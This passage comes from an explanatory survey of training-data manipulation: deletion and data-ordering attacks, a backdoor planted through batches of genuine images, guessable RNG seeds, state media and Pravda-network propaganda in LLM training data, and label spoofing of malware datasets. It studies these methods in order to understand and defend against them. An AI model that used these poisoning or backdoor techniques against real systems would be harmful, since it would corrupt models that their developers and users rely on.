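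The attack works because a model's answer for a case depends heavily on the training examples that resemble it. Suppose the target is one diseased patient at Clinic B. If the attacker deletes the diseased scans most like this patient's, the similar scans that remain are mostly healthy, and the model's boundary between the two labels can shift so that it labels the patient healthy. The limit on how far deletion can move an average offers little protection, because the deleted scans all closely resemble the target's.

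Barash and colleagues' simplest method deletes the target's nearest neighbours whose label is not the one the attacker wants, and for most models it requires no knowledge of how the model works. Their stronger methods retrain the model, or a substitute for it, on many reduced datasets and keep the deletions that work best.

They also proved that omission can succeed under simplified conditions. The region around the target must already contain enough examples with the label the attacker wants, because deletion can't create any. The proof therefore doesn't cover a target surrounded entirely by examples of its own class. The overall error stays low only if the deleted examples represent a small part of the population.

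In the experiments, the attacker could delete at most the square root of the number of training examples. That was 20 images out of 400 in the tests on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The same limit would allow the attacker to delete 316 of the two clinics' 100,000 scans.

| Data | Model | Success if the attacker knows the model | Success if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two digits | Small neural network | 100% | 45% |
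| MNIST, two digits | Naive Bayes | 100% | 80% |
| Artificial data | Support vector machine | 87% | 48% |
| Artificial data | Decision tree | 85% | 90% |
| Artificial data | Naive Bayes | 58% | 17% |
| IMDB film reviews | Convolutional network | 80% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Three deep networks | not reported | 14% to 25% |

Knowing the model usually helped the attacker a lot. The decision tree was an exception, because deleting neighbours worked better against it than the more elaborate searches did, though an attacker who knew the model could also have used this simpler method. Most of these figures come from 50 trials each, so the true rate behind a measured 80% could easily be 70% or 90%.

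The CIFAR-10 results are the closest to a realistic attack, because the models were deep networks that the attacker didn't know. The attack failed at least three times in four. Barash and colleagues point out that it still did better than the attacks in an established poisoning benchmark. On two of the three networks, omission succeeded 14.5% of the time on average, against 8.5% for the benchmark attacks.

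Barash and colleagues acknowledge that the success rates against unknown models need to improve, and that a developer who knows how many records to expect could notice the omission. The datasets were also small, with only 2,500 training images for the CIFAR-10 models. In a collection of millions, a target may have far more lookalikes than the attacker can delete, although the experiments don't establish this.

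### Finding the few records that a result depends on

Searching for the best deletions by retraining is slow, since there are about $3\times10^{33}$ ways to leave 20 records out of 400. In 2020 Broderick, Giordano and Meager published a much faster method, the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation. It is a check on statistical analyses rather than an attack. Analysts can use it to see whether a conclusion would survive losing the small fraction of the data that most supports it.

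Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, describe how it works. Give each record $n$ a weight $w_n$, which is 1 if the analyst keeps the record and 0 if the analyst drops it. The result of the analysis is then a function $\phi(w)$ of the weights. If the analyst treats the weights as continuous, calculus gives an approximation for the result after dropping some records:

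$$\phi(w)\approx\phi(1,\dots,1)-\sum_{n\text{ dropped}}\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial w_n}$$

A record's influence is the derivative of the result with respect to that record's weight. The approximation treats influences as additive, so to lower the result as much as possible by dropping 20 records, the analyst drops the 20 with the highest influence. The analyst then repeats the analysis without them to check whether the conclusion changes.

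A conclusion can have very strong statistical support and still fail this check. For example, a million measurements might follow a bell curve with an average 0.01 standard deviations above zero. The standard error is 0.001 standard deviations, so the average is ten standard errors from zero, too far to attribute to chance. But dropping the highest 0.33% of the measurements brings the average down to zero. With a hundred million measurements, the standard error would be ten times smaller, but dropping the highest 0.33% would still bring the average to zero.

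Huang and colleagues applied the method to rankings of language models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model $i$ beats model $j$ depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

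Huang and colleagues test a leaderboard's top ranking by looking for votes whose removal would put another model ahead of the leader. The removed votes need not compare those two models, because all the scores are linked. Dropping 0.003% of the votes, or one or two in 50,000, was enough to change the leader on Chatbot Arena. The check took less than three minutes on a laptop for a dataset of about that size.

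Huang and colleagues recalculated the scores after dropping the votes, so every reported reversal is certain. A ranking that passes the check may still be fragile, since the approximation can miss the most damaging votes. Rankings from MT-bench, a set of carefully written questions with expert judges, were notably more robust. Rankings based on human votes were about as fragile overall as those based on the votes of AI judges.

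When removing one or two votes reverses a ranking, it mostly means that the leading models were almost tied. Similarly, deleting a few training examples can change a classifier's answer for a scan close to its decision boundary. Huang and colleagues tested leaderboards, but they note that developers also use the Bradley–Terry model to train reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Their results don't show how sensitive a reward model would be to such deletions.

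The method helps developers decide which records to re-examine. Like anomaly detection, though, it only works on records that are still in the dataset.

### Changing the order of the batches

An attacker who controls the order of the data can harm a model without adding or deleting any data. For each batch, the training program computes the gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest) and moves the model's parameters a small step in the opposite direction. This method, stochastic gradient descent, relies on random batches, whose gradients on average match the gradient for the whole training set.

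*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks that take over the random choice of which examples a model trains on next. The attacker needs access to something that handles the data before they reach the model, such as the disk, the operating system, the storage service or the sampling software. Without access to the model itself, the attacker can train a smaller substitute on the same batches and use its errors to estimate which examples are difficult for the real model.

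Two batches are enough to see why order matters. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be their gradients at the starting point $\theta$, let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as the parameters move, and let $\eta$ be the step size. After the first step, the parameters are at $\theta-\eta g_1$. The second batch's gradient there is about $g_2-\eta H_2g_1$, so the two steps together lead to

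$$\theta-\eta(g_1+g_2)+\eta^2H_2g_1$$

Swapping the two batches changes the last, second-order term to $\eta^2H_1g_2$ but leaves their main effect the same.

Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, currently at 0.5. Batch A pulls it towards 0 with gradient $\theta$, and batch B pulls it towards 1 with gradient $\theta-1$. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, training on A and then B moves the parameter to 0.45 and then to 0.505. Training on B and then A moves it to 0.55 and then to 0.495. The later batch has slightly more influence, so the final values differ by $\eta^2$, or 0.01.

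Over $N$ batches, the second-order term is a sum over every pair of batches:

$$\eta^2\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j}H_j\,g_k$$

A training set of 50,000 images in batches of 32 has about 1.2 million pairs of batches. Many of the effects of order cancel out when the batches are shuffled randomly, but an attacker can arrange the batches so that these effects accumulate. Calculating the worst order exactly would take a lot of computation, so Shumailov and colleagues sorted the data by the size of the model's error, which roughly indicates the size of the gradient.

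They tried this in two ways. In batch reordering, the attacker changes the order of the batches but not their contents. In batch reshuffling, the attacker sorts the individual examples and forms new batches from them. The table shows accuracy on test data with batches of 32. CIFAR-100 contains photographs in 100 classes, and AG News contains news articles.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Batches reordered | Examples reshuffled |
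|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 78–80% | 26–31% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76% | 51–54% | 18–31% |
| AG News | 91% | 90–92% | 57–89% |

The reshuffling figures are the best results each model reached. On the photographs, the models peaked during the first epoch (a full pass through the training data), while the attacker was still collecting the examples. After that, they did little better than guessing.

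Shumailov and colleagues explain why reshuffling examples does so much more damage than reordering batches. The attack depends on how much the gradients differ from batch to batch. Randomly mixed batches resemble one another, so changing their order has little effect. Sorting the individual examples produces batches that are very different from the training set as a whole.

Batch reordering is also less effective when the contents of the batches change between epochs. In the experiments behind the table, they stayed the same. When Shumailov and colleagues drew new random batches at the start of each epoch, as training programs commonly do, reordering lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100. The reshuffling attack still ruined the CIFAR-10 models.

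A brief attack can have a lasting effect. When Shumailov and colleagues sorted the batches in only the tenth epoch, accuracy was still 3 points lower at the hundredth. But reshuffling lowers accuracy so much that any ordinary test would expose the damage, so it is better suited to sabotage than to hidden manipulation.

These versions of the attack also require training for more than one epoch, because the attacker uses the first epoch to collect examples. Developers often train large language models on most of their text only once, in which case an attacker would have to know the data in advance.

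### Genuine batches that imitate a poisoned one

The same researchers also used genuine images to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The usual method is to add images that carry the trigger and a false label. But a training step depends on a batch only through its average gradient. If a batch of ordinary images has nearly the same gradient as a batch of poisoned ones, it will move the model in nearly the same direction. The attacker therefore looks for genuine examples that minimise

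$$\big\|\nabla L(\text{poisoned batch})-\nabla L(\text{genuine batch})\big\|$$

The poisoned batch exists only on the attacker's side, as a pattern to imitate. The model never sees the trigger or a false label.

Genuine examples can imitate a target gradient only if their own gradients vary in the directions needed to produce it. Suppose a model has two parameters, and for every genuine example the second component of the gradient is twice the first. Any average of these gradients has the same property, so no batch of genuine examples can imitate a gradient whose two components are equal. A larger dataset gives the attacker more batches to choose from, and Shumailov and colleagues expect the attack to become more effective as datasets grow.

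They tested it on VGG16, an image-recognition network, after ten epochs of normal training on CIFAR-10. One trigger was a flag-like pattern over the whole image, and the other was nine white lines. The table shows how often the network gave an image with the trigger the attacker's chosen label. The ranges are standard deviations across the possible target labels.

| Training | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
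|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| Ordinary poisoning with marked images | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Genuine images, flag, with model access | 91 ± 13% | 77 ± 17% | 69 ± 21% |
| Genuine images, flag, without access | 56 ± 20% | 49 ± 23% | 68 ± 19% |
| Genuine images, white lines, with access | 34 ± 7% | 25 ± 4% | 22 ± 4% |
| Genuine images, white lines, without access | 18 ± 4% | 17 ± 5% | 16 ± 4% |

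In their summary, Shumailov and colleagues report 91 ± 13% with access to the model and 68 ± 19% without it, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoning. These are the best results for each kind of attacker, and they come from different batch sizes. At a batch size of 32, the result is 35 points lower without access to the model, while at 128 there is almost no difference. The white lines worked much worse, and without access to the model they barely beat chance.

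The backdoor hardly changed accuracy on images without the trigger. With the flag trigger and batches of 32, accuracy was 78% when the attacker had access to the model and 80% when they did not, compared with 80% for a model trained normally. The backdoor is therefore much harder to notice than the reshuffling attacks.

In the backdoor attack that Shumailov and colleagues describe as a matter of data order, the attacker also repeats some examples and leaves others out to build the imitating batches. They call this batch replacement. The files on disk stay the same, but the model learns from a different mix of them. A log of how often the program loaded each example might therefore reveal this attack, but it would not reveal pure reordering.

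### Random number generators as a way in

Shumailov and colleagues concluded in 2021 that developers should be able to show where the randomness in their training comes from. *One RNG to Rule Them All*, by Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), finds no agreed practice for handling this across 13 machine learning frameworks and libraries.

Most of this software uses a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so anyone who learns the seed can work out the order of the batches, the model's starting parameters and other random choices made during training.

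Some seeds are easy to guess. Prabhu and colleagues found that Keras, a widely used library, sets its default seed from the fixed text "global_seed". PyTorch normally takes its seed from the operating system's source of randomness, but on 32-bit Windows it uses the system time. JAX leaves the choice of seed to the user. Fixed seeds are useful because they let researchers repeat an experiment exactly. Prabhu and colleagues warned the developers about the weaknesses before publishing, so some defaults may have changed.

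A random seed taken from the clock is easy to guess. In one example, an attacker knows to within ten seconds when a server started. If the clock counts microseconds, there are only 10 million possible seeds, and a computer can try them all. The example concerns random noise that protects people's privacy, but the same arithmetic applies to a seed that sets the order of training data.

Predicting the order is much less powerful than controlling it. Someone who can only set the seed has to choose among the shuffles the generator can produce, and it is extremely unlikely that any of them sorts the examples by difficulty. Imitating a poisoned batch requires control over what goes into each batch, so the attacker would probably have to tamper with the generator or the code that uses it. Consistent with this, Prabhu and colleagues' classification of attacks lists damage to performance, privacy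 and fairness as possible aims of an attack on the seed, but lists backdoors only for attacks that compromise a software library or the framework.

Prabhu and colleagues cite Shumailov and colleagues' results for the harm that reordering does, so their survey is better evidence that attackers can gain the access they need than that the attack works on current models. They also cite research that extends the idea to other random choices in training. An attacker who controls how a program randomly crops or recolours training images, for example, can plant a backdoor. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and an attacker who controls it can make the model worse at recognising chosen classes.

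RNGGuard, a proposed defence, searches a library's source code for functions that use random numbers and replaces the unsafe ones while the program runs. When tested on PyTorch, it slowed programs moderately. A version that also runs statistical tests on the random numbers slowed them much more.

Such tests check whether the numbers look random, and according to Prabhu and colleagues, none of the frameworks they studied runs a full set of them on its generators. But a malicious data loader could ignore the generator's output and sort the examples, and the random numbers would still pass every test. To catch this, a developer would have to compare the order in which the program read the examples with the order that a recorded seed should have produced.

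## Skewed web data and its effect on language models

An attacker needs access to the developer's storage or software to reorder a model's batches, but not to change the mix of text on the public web, where developers of large language models collect much of their training text. Before a crawler (a program that copies web pages) arrives, governments and publishers have influenced which pages exist and which ones it may copy.

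In the selection formula, a government that floods the web with one kind of page raises the expected number of copies of that kind, and a publisher that blocks crawlers cuts its own pages' chance of selection to almost zero. Censorship is harder to describe with the formula. If the population is "pages on the web", a developer can sample a censored web perfectly, because the pages that people were afraid to write aren't in that population. The sample is skewed only relative to something wider, such as what people in the country think or what journalists there would have reported, and nobody has a list of the unwritten pages to compare it with.

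### Publishers that block crawlers

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured how the mix of state media in web data has changed. They searched FineWeb, a filtered collection of training text drawn from Common Crawl's regular copies of the web. They classed each outlet as controlled or independent based on its rating in State Media Monitor, a database of state and public media. "State media" here therefore includes both the BBC and the Russian broadcaster RT.

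In the English crawls, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Most of the rise came in two jumps. In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent ones held steady. In 2024 independent pages fell several-fold while controlled pages changed far less, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers opting out of web crawlers. They date this second jump to late 2024, but in their crawl-by-crawl figures the controlled share was already about 80% in the first half of that year.

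State media is a small and shrinking part of the English web, so the 93% figure should be read alongside a second number. The last two rows of this table come from multiplying the first two.

| | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State media, share of all English pages | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets, share of state media pages | 39% | 93% |
| Controlled outlets, share of all English pages | 0.14% | 0.18% |
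| Independent outlets, share of all English pages | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of the whole collection rose by about a quarter, while independent outlets' share fell by about 94%. The rise to 93% is therefore mostly due to the loss of independent content. A publisher may block crawlers only to protect its work, but if independent publishers do so more often than controlled ones, their separate decisions skew the sample.

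The series also depends on which outlets count as controlled. Li and colleagues apply the 2025 ratings to every year. In 2025 State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled, so the agency's roughly 9 million pages, more than a tenth of the English total, count as controlled back to 2013. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises, from 33% to 82%, but the final figure is 11 points lower than with the 2025 ratings.

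These figures describe open web collections. A company that ran its own crawler, or paid publishers for their archives, would have a different mix. The count doesn't include private newspapers. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that news pages would make a better denominator than all pages.

FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that stays online can enter the dataset many times. The 79 million English state media articles come from only 21 million distinct addresses, an average of nearly four copies each. This repetition increases state media's share of the dataset only if its pages recur more often than others. That is plausible because state media pages tend to stay unchanged, but Li and colleagues don't compare them with other pages.

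Small languages are more exposed to state media, which supplies 17.8% of Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual counterpart, 8.3% of Turkmen and 7.8% of Belarusian, compared with 1.0% of Russian and 0.2% of Chinese. The Uyghur share is only about 30,000 pages, so a government can publish fairly little and still become a major source in a language with so little other text online. But a high share isn't always a sign of government control, since Māori's 6.8% comes entirely from independent public media.

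### Chinese state media in training data

In six studies, Waight, Yang and colleagues examined whether such a skew changes a model's answers (*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, *Nature*, May 2026). They call the mechanism "institutional influence", meaning that a state shapes the training data through its control over the institutions that produce text. The studies differ in what they can establish.

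| Study | What the researchers did | What the result can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matched Chinese web text against state-coordinated text | Such text is in an open training corpus |
| 2 | Had commercial models complete phrases from state media | The models have probably trained on such text |
| 3 | Trained an open model further on state media | Such training causes more favourable answers in that model |
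| 4 and 5 | Put the same questions in Chinese and in English | The language of a question affects the answer, for whatever reason |
| 6 | Compared 37 countries | Answers correlate with press freedom |

The first study used CulturaX, an open multilingual collection of web text. The researchers compared its Chinese documents with state-scripted articles and material from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party app, and counted a match when the five-word sequences were similar enough. According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the researchers' companion website, 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. That is about 41 times the share of CulturaX that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. The rate is far higher among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, peaking at 24% for keywords about the Party's plenums.

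The 1.64% is about eight times the 0.2% that Li and colleagues found for Chinese. The collections and definitions differ, but part of the gap probably comes from the method. Li and colleagues matched web addresses, which misses state articles reprinted on commercial news sites, while text matching finds them. A developer who blocked every state outlet's address might therefore still collect much of what those outlets wrote.

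Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of it in the models. The researchers gave each model the first half of a distinctive phrase and checked whether it produced the second half. Models completed 3% to 10% of the state media phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases from general web text. *Memorization Evidence*, which covers the test in detail, counts a completion if its edit distance from the real ending, scaled for length, is below 0.4. This standard is fairly loose, because a completion can contain quite a few wrong characters and still count. Official language is also formulaic, so a model might guess some endings without having seen the exact phrase.

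### What further training did to Llama 2

The third study is the one that tests causation. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, and continued its pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) on a known set of documents. They then asked it about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and had a judge compare each answer with one from a baseline version without the extra pretraining. A score of 50% would mean no difference between the two.

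After further pretraining on 6,400 articles of scripted state media, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the baseline in nearly 80% of comparisons when prompted in Chinese. This comparison alone can't separate the effect of propaganda from that of any further pretraining, so the researchers also trained one version on unscripted state-controlled media and another on general web text from CulturaX. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that all three datasets made the answers more favourable to the government, and that the scripted articles had the largest effect.

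So the 80% figure overstates the effect of the scripted articles alone. The difference between the scripted and CulturaX versions is the better measure, although CulturaX is an imperfect control because it also contains state text.

The effect also spread to other languages. It was largest in those with similar writing systems, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese, where the model breaks text into many of the same pieces. A developer who measures a skew one language at a time could miss this spread.

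The experiment gives convincing evidence of the direction of the effect but much weaker evidence of its size. Llama 2 is an old and fairly small model, and it was trained on the articles all together at the end of pretraining, whereas a commercial model would be trained on them scattered among a vast number of other documents. Backdoor attacks can also work with a few poisoned documents, but here the articles were ordinary published news and the change appeared without a trigger.

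### Chinese answers and English answers

If commercial models have absorbed Chinese state media, they should describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Nine human annotators, who did not know the original language of each answer, rated the Chinese one more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Larger audits used language models as judges. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8% of pairs for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus (Fortune, 2026). The pattern also held for questions from real users.

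Those models were old by the time the paper appeared (both Claude models are third-generation), and the researchers repeated the audit on nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to *Model Audit*, all nine still gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

The new percentages can't be compared directly with the old ones. A panel of six models replaced the single judge, and the researchers excluded questions that a model had refused in either language, because under the original rules a refusal usually lost to a real answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro 22.5%, so their results cover a smaller and probably less sensitive set. The phrase-completion results are also hard to compare with the earlier ones. Newer models completed more phrases, but they also received a different instruction and were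 allowed longer answers. Comparing state media with general web text within each model is more reliable, and the newer models again completed phrases from state media at least as often as those from general web text.

The audit compares a model's answers in two languages, neither of which is a neutral standard, so it can understate bias that appears in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China won only 59% of comparisons, but its English answers were already strongly favourable, which left little room for a gap.

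The audit also cannot establish where the difference comes from. State media is a good candidate given the Llama experiment, but patriotic posts and self-censorship by ordinary users of the Chinese web could also contribute. A developer might also have tuned a model to answer Chinese speakers more cautiously.

The sixth study widened the comparison to 37 countries that each have one dominant language. The researchers asked 6,051 questions about leaders and institutions, in that language and in English. Answers in the local language tended to be more favourable than the English ones in countries where the press is less free. In countries with a free press there was little difference, and the local answers were sometimes slightly less favourable. When the study was repeated with newer models, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, which is very strong for a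 comparison of countries. However, according to *Cross-National Audit*, the repeat again excluded refusals, which ranged from 2.5% of questions for GPT-5.5 to 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Waight and colleagues describe this result as correlational. Using English answers about the same country as the baseline rules out some other explanations, such as one leader having a better record than another, but it doesn't rule out differences between the languages. Countries with little press freedom may also have less independent writing online for reasons such as poverty, and developers may test their models less in those countries' languages.

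Training data can also be politically skewed without censorship. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified samples from six mostly English training sets and found left-leaning documents between 1.7 and 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data and those of the models had a correlation of 0.88, though this doesn't prove that the data caused the models' stances. It is hard to say how far these sets are skewed because nobody has established the right ratio. Possible targets include an equal split or a ratio that matches the opinions of a country's voters.

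### The dispute over the Pravda network

Some researchers suspect that a Russian operation has been publishing text for language models to train on, whereas Chinese state media mostly addresses human readers. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) set out the case in *TildeOpen LLM*, a paper on a European language model. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a coordinated group of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe. Later investigators of the group, often called the Pravda network, counted over 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone and concluded that its main aim was apparently to flood training data, a tactic now known as LLM grooming. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their responses.

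Other researchers blame gaps in the available information. On their account, a chatbot repeats such a claim because hardly anyone else has written about it. Simple arithmetic shows why this could matter more than the total volume. If the network publishes $k$ articles on a subject and everyone else publishes $m$, the network's share is

$$\frac{k}{k+m}$$

A thousand fake articles make up 0.1% of the pages on a subject with a million genuine articles, but about 95% of the pages on an invented small-town scandal that only 50 other pages mention.

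An audit built around the network's own stories therefore tests the model on the topics where the network's influence is strongest. The resulting rate may be accurate for those questions but is a poor guide to how often people get a false answer in ordinary use. The two explanations are less opposed than they seem, because flooding works best where other coverage is scarce. Flooding also needs no careful timing, unlike editing Wikipedia just before a developer copies the site.

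There is sharper disagreement about whether chatbots learn the false claims in training. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so they can repeat a Pravda article they never saw in training. Removing a site from the search results stops this at once, but a claim learned in training stays in the model until the developer changes it. An auditor could tell the two sources apart by asking the same model the same questions with its search tool switched off. If the false claims disappear, they probably came from the search results.

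Li and colleagues isolated the effect of retrieval in an experiment on 251 disputed territories by changing only the documents that the models could consult. Documents from one country's state media moved the answers towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with English-language articles, which states write for foreign readers. These articles sharply raised measured geopolitical bias, defined as the relative difference in agreement with Wikipedia between answers in the controlling country's language and those in the other claimants' languages. Pooling the media of all the countries claiming a territory made the answers more consistent across languages.

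They also report that state media made answers less factual in 8 of 16 settings, while Wikipedia made them more factual in 7 of 8. However, they scored factuality by agreement with Wikipedia, which makes the comparison less informative. The four models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, were also old.

Retrieval alone could produce answers like those NewsGuard found. The Llama experiment makes a training effect plausible too, but that model was trained on a deliberately chosen amount of Chinese articles. NewsGuard's result is good evidence that chatbots repeated the network's claims, but only weak evidence that their training data included the network's content.

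### TildeOpen's filter

Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, acted on the risk when it built TildeOpen, an open model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages. The model's training data came partly from CulturaX and FineWeb's multilingual counterpart, and Bergmanis and colleagues removed Russian propaganda from these data in two steps.

The team first discarded pages from blacklisted addresses in every language, including Russian state outlets under EU sanctions and the Pravda network. They describe compliance with these restrictions as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice. They then chose to apply a second filter only to Russian. A program sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 clusters by vocabulary, and the team deleted clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

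Their reason is the censorship described at the start of this section. In Russia, publicly opposing the war in Ukraine can lead to up to 15 years in prison, and another law bans most favourable writing about LGBT people. Russian pages on these subjects are therefore likely to give the state's view whatever their writers believe, and Bergmanis and colleagues did not want a model to learn that view as a consensus.

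The filter is itself a selection mechanism. It selects by subject, not opinion, so it deletes an exiled journalist's report on the war along with a ministry's. The 5% is also concentrated in the deleted subjects, where Russian documents have a close to zero chance of selection and no weighting can bring them back. The model must then learn about the war mainly from sources in other languages, with whatever slant those sources have. A filter that removed only pro-government documents would keep the journalist's report, but somebody would have to judge the opinion of each text and so decide the balance directly.

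Bergmanis and colleagues partly concede this, warning that strict filtering may lose social and cultural nuance, for example from forums where Russians discuss public affairs.

The decision by TildeOpen's developers to filter only Russian by subject is harder to defend. They argue that the other languages come from places where people can express a plurality of views. Yet Li and colleagues found that state media makes up 3.1% of Hungarian pages, 3.4% of Turkish pages and 7.0% of Serbian pages in Latin script, compared with 1.0% of Russian pages. TildeOpen supports all three of those other languages, and in each of them over 90% of the state media content comes from outlets under editorial control. Russian may still deserve special treatment, because controlling state outlets restricts speech less than a law that silences everyone else, but the difference is one of degree.

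Whether the filter worked is unknown. Bergmanis and colleagues ran no political bias tests, partly because suitable ones don't exist for most of the model's languages, and they warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. Training a second model without the filter would have allowed a direct comparison, but training at this scale was too expensive for such experiments.

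## False labels, source tags and other metadata that training acts on

A false metadata field does harm only if a filter, a weighting rule, the training program or the model itself reads it. For example, TildeOpen's second filter applied only to documents classified as Russian, so it would have missed a Russian page misclassified as Ukrainian. A wrong date on the same page would not have affected the filtering, because the filter didn't use dates.

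| Field | Decision that depends on it | Effect if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Which answer the model learns to give | The model learns a wrong answer for this example and similar ones |
| Source | Whether to keep a document, and how much weight to give it | Text from an unreliable site counts as much as text from a trusted one |
| Date | Whether an example is recent enough to keep, and which period a time-aware model connects it with | Outdated facts pass as current |
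| Language | Which filters apply, and how much text each language contributes | A document escapes a filter or skews the mix of languages |
| Quality score | Whether to keep a document | Good text drops out or bad text gets in |
| Group attribute | How much weight each group gets, and whose error rates a fairness requirement compares | The correction is aimed at the wrong people |
| Record count | How much a participant's contribution counts in shared training | A participant gains or loses influence |

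The source field can affect how much weight a document gets in training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in a modern training collection, but developers often give it extra weight, according to *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). If a developer counts every Wikipedia page three times, a page falsely tagged as Wikipedia also counts three times.

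An accurate source tag can also mislead. The 2026 paper is about text that outsiders place on other people's web pages. The page's address is correct but is a poor guide to who wrote the added text.

A small error in a quality score can determine whether a page is kept in a dataset. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) describes how pages are scored for FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. A program gives each page a score from 0 to 5, rounds it to the nearest whole number and keeps the page if the result is at least 3. An error that lowers a page's score from 2.51 to 2.49 would therefore remove it.

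### Moving 1,000 tags between the clinics

Suppose someone picks 1,000 of Clinic B's diseased scans at random and changes their clinic tag from B to A. A faulty import script could do the same.

| | Scans | Diseased | Share diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, before | 90,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Clinic A, after | 91,000 | 10,000 | 11.0% |
| Clinic B, before | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Clinic B, after | 9,000 | 1,000 | 11.1% |
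| Both, before and after | 100,000 | 11,000 | 11% |

The retagging leaves every image and label unchanged, along with the total number of scans and the overall disease rate, but it makes two clinics with very different patients look alike. Deleting those 1,000 scans instead would give Clinic B the same figures, but it would leave the collection 1,000 scans short and would not distort Clinic A's figures.

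If the model receives the tag and the images don't reveal the clinic, it learns half the true odds for Clinic B's patients, just as it would after the deletion. For Clinic A's patients, it learns 10/9 of the true odds, so a patient with a true risk of 48% scores just above 50% and gets a follow-up even though the true risk is below the hospital's threshold.

False tags can do damage through weighting even if the model never receives the tags. To make the clinics count equally, the developer now gives each scan tagged B about ten times the weight of a scan tagged A. The retagged scans get the lower weight, so the weighted share of disease comes out at 11% instead of 15%. If the model receives only images but can recognise Clinic B's scans by their look, it learns that about 12% of them show disease instead of the correct 20%, because half of the diseased ones were retagged and get the lower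 weight.

Developers can also use the tag to select training data. A developer who trains a separate model for Clinic B on the scans tagged B gets the same depleted set that the deletion would have left.

Retagging does not change a model that learns from the images alone, without weights or filters based on the clinic, because every term in the training error stays the same. If the images reveal the clinic, this model can still learn that the disease is twice as common at Clinic B.

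Recognisable images are much less of a safeguard if the model also receives the tag. Of the scans that look like Clinic B's, 11.1% of those tagged Clinic B are diseased, compared with all 1,000 of those tagged Clinic A. A flexible model can learn both patterns. It will then underestimate the risk of real Clinic B patients, whose images and tags agree, and treat a mismatch between image and tag as a sign of disease.

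### Antivirus verdicts as labels

Training always uses the label, so an attacker who can't edit the labels may try to influence the people or software that assign them. In malware detection, software assigns most labels. Developers of Android malware detectors often collect samples from VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through more than 70 antivirus programs. They label an app as malware if enough of those programs flag it.

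*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on this arrangement called label spoofing. The attacker takes a harmless app, adds a small file that antivirus programs already recognise as malicious, repackages the app and uploads it. One such file, in an image format, is only 55 bytes long. The added file doesn't change how the app behaves, but antivirus programs detect it and wrongly label the app as malicious.

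The attacker puts the file in a resources folder, which antivirus programs scan but many machine learning detectors ignore. Lan and colleagues studied three programs that turn an app into the features a model learns from. Drebin lists the app's permissions, the Android functions it calls and the network addresses in its code, while MaMaDroid and MalScan describe patterns in the calls its code makes. None of them uses the resources folder. The attack therefore changes the app's file but not its features, so the model trains on the original features with a false label.

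To test whether this fools the labelling process, the researchers uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. Antivirus programs flagged all 160, and an average of 13 out of 62 programs flagged each one. No program flagged any of the 20,284 control apps, which the researchers had repackaged without the added file. This is convincing evidence that the added file causes the false verdicts. However, whether a verdict becomes a label depends on the developer's threshold. For example, 13 detections would meet a threshold of 10 but not one of 20.

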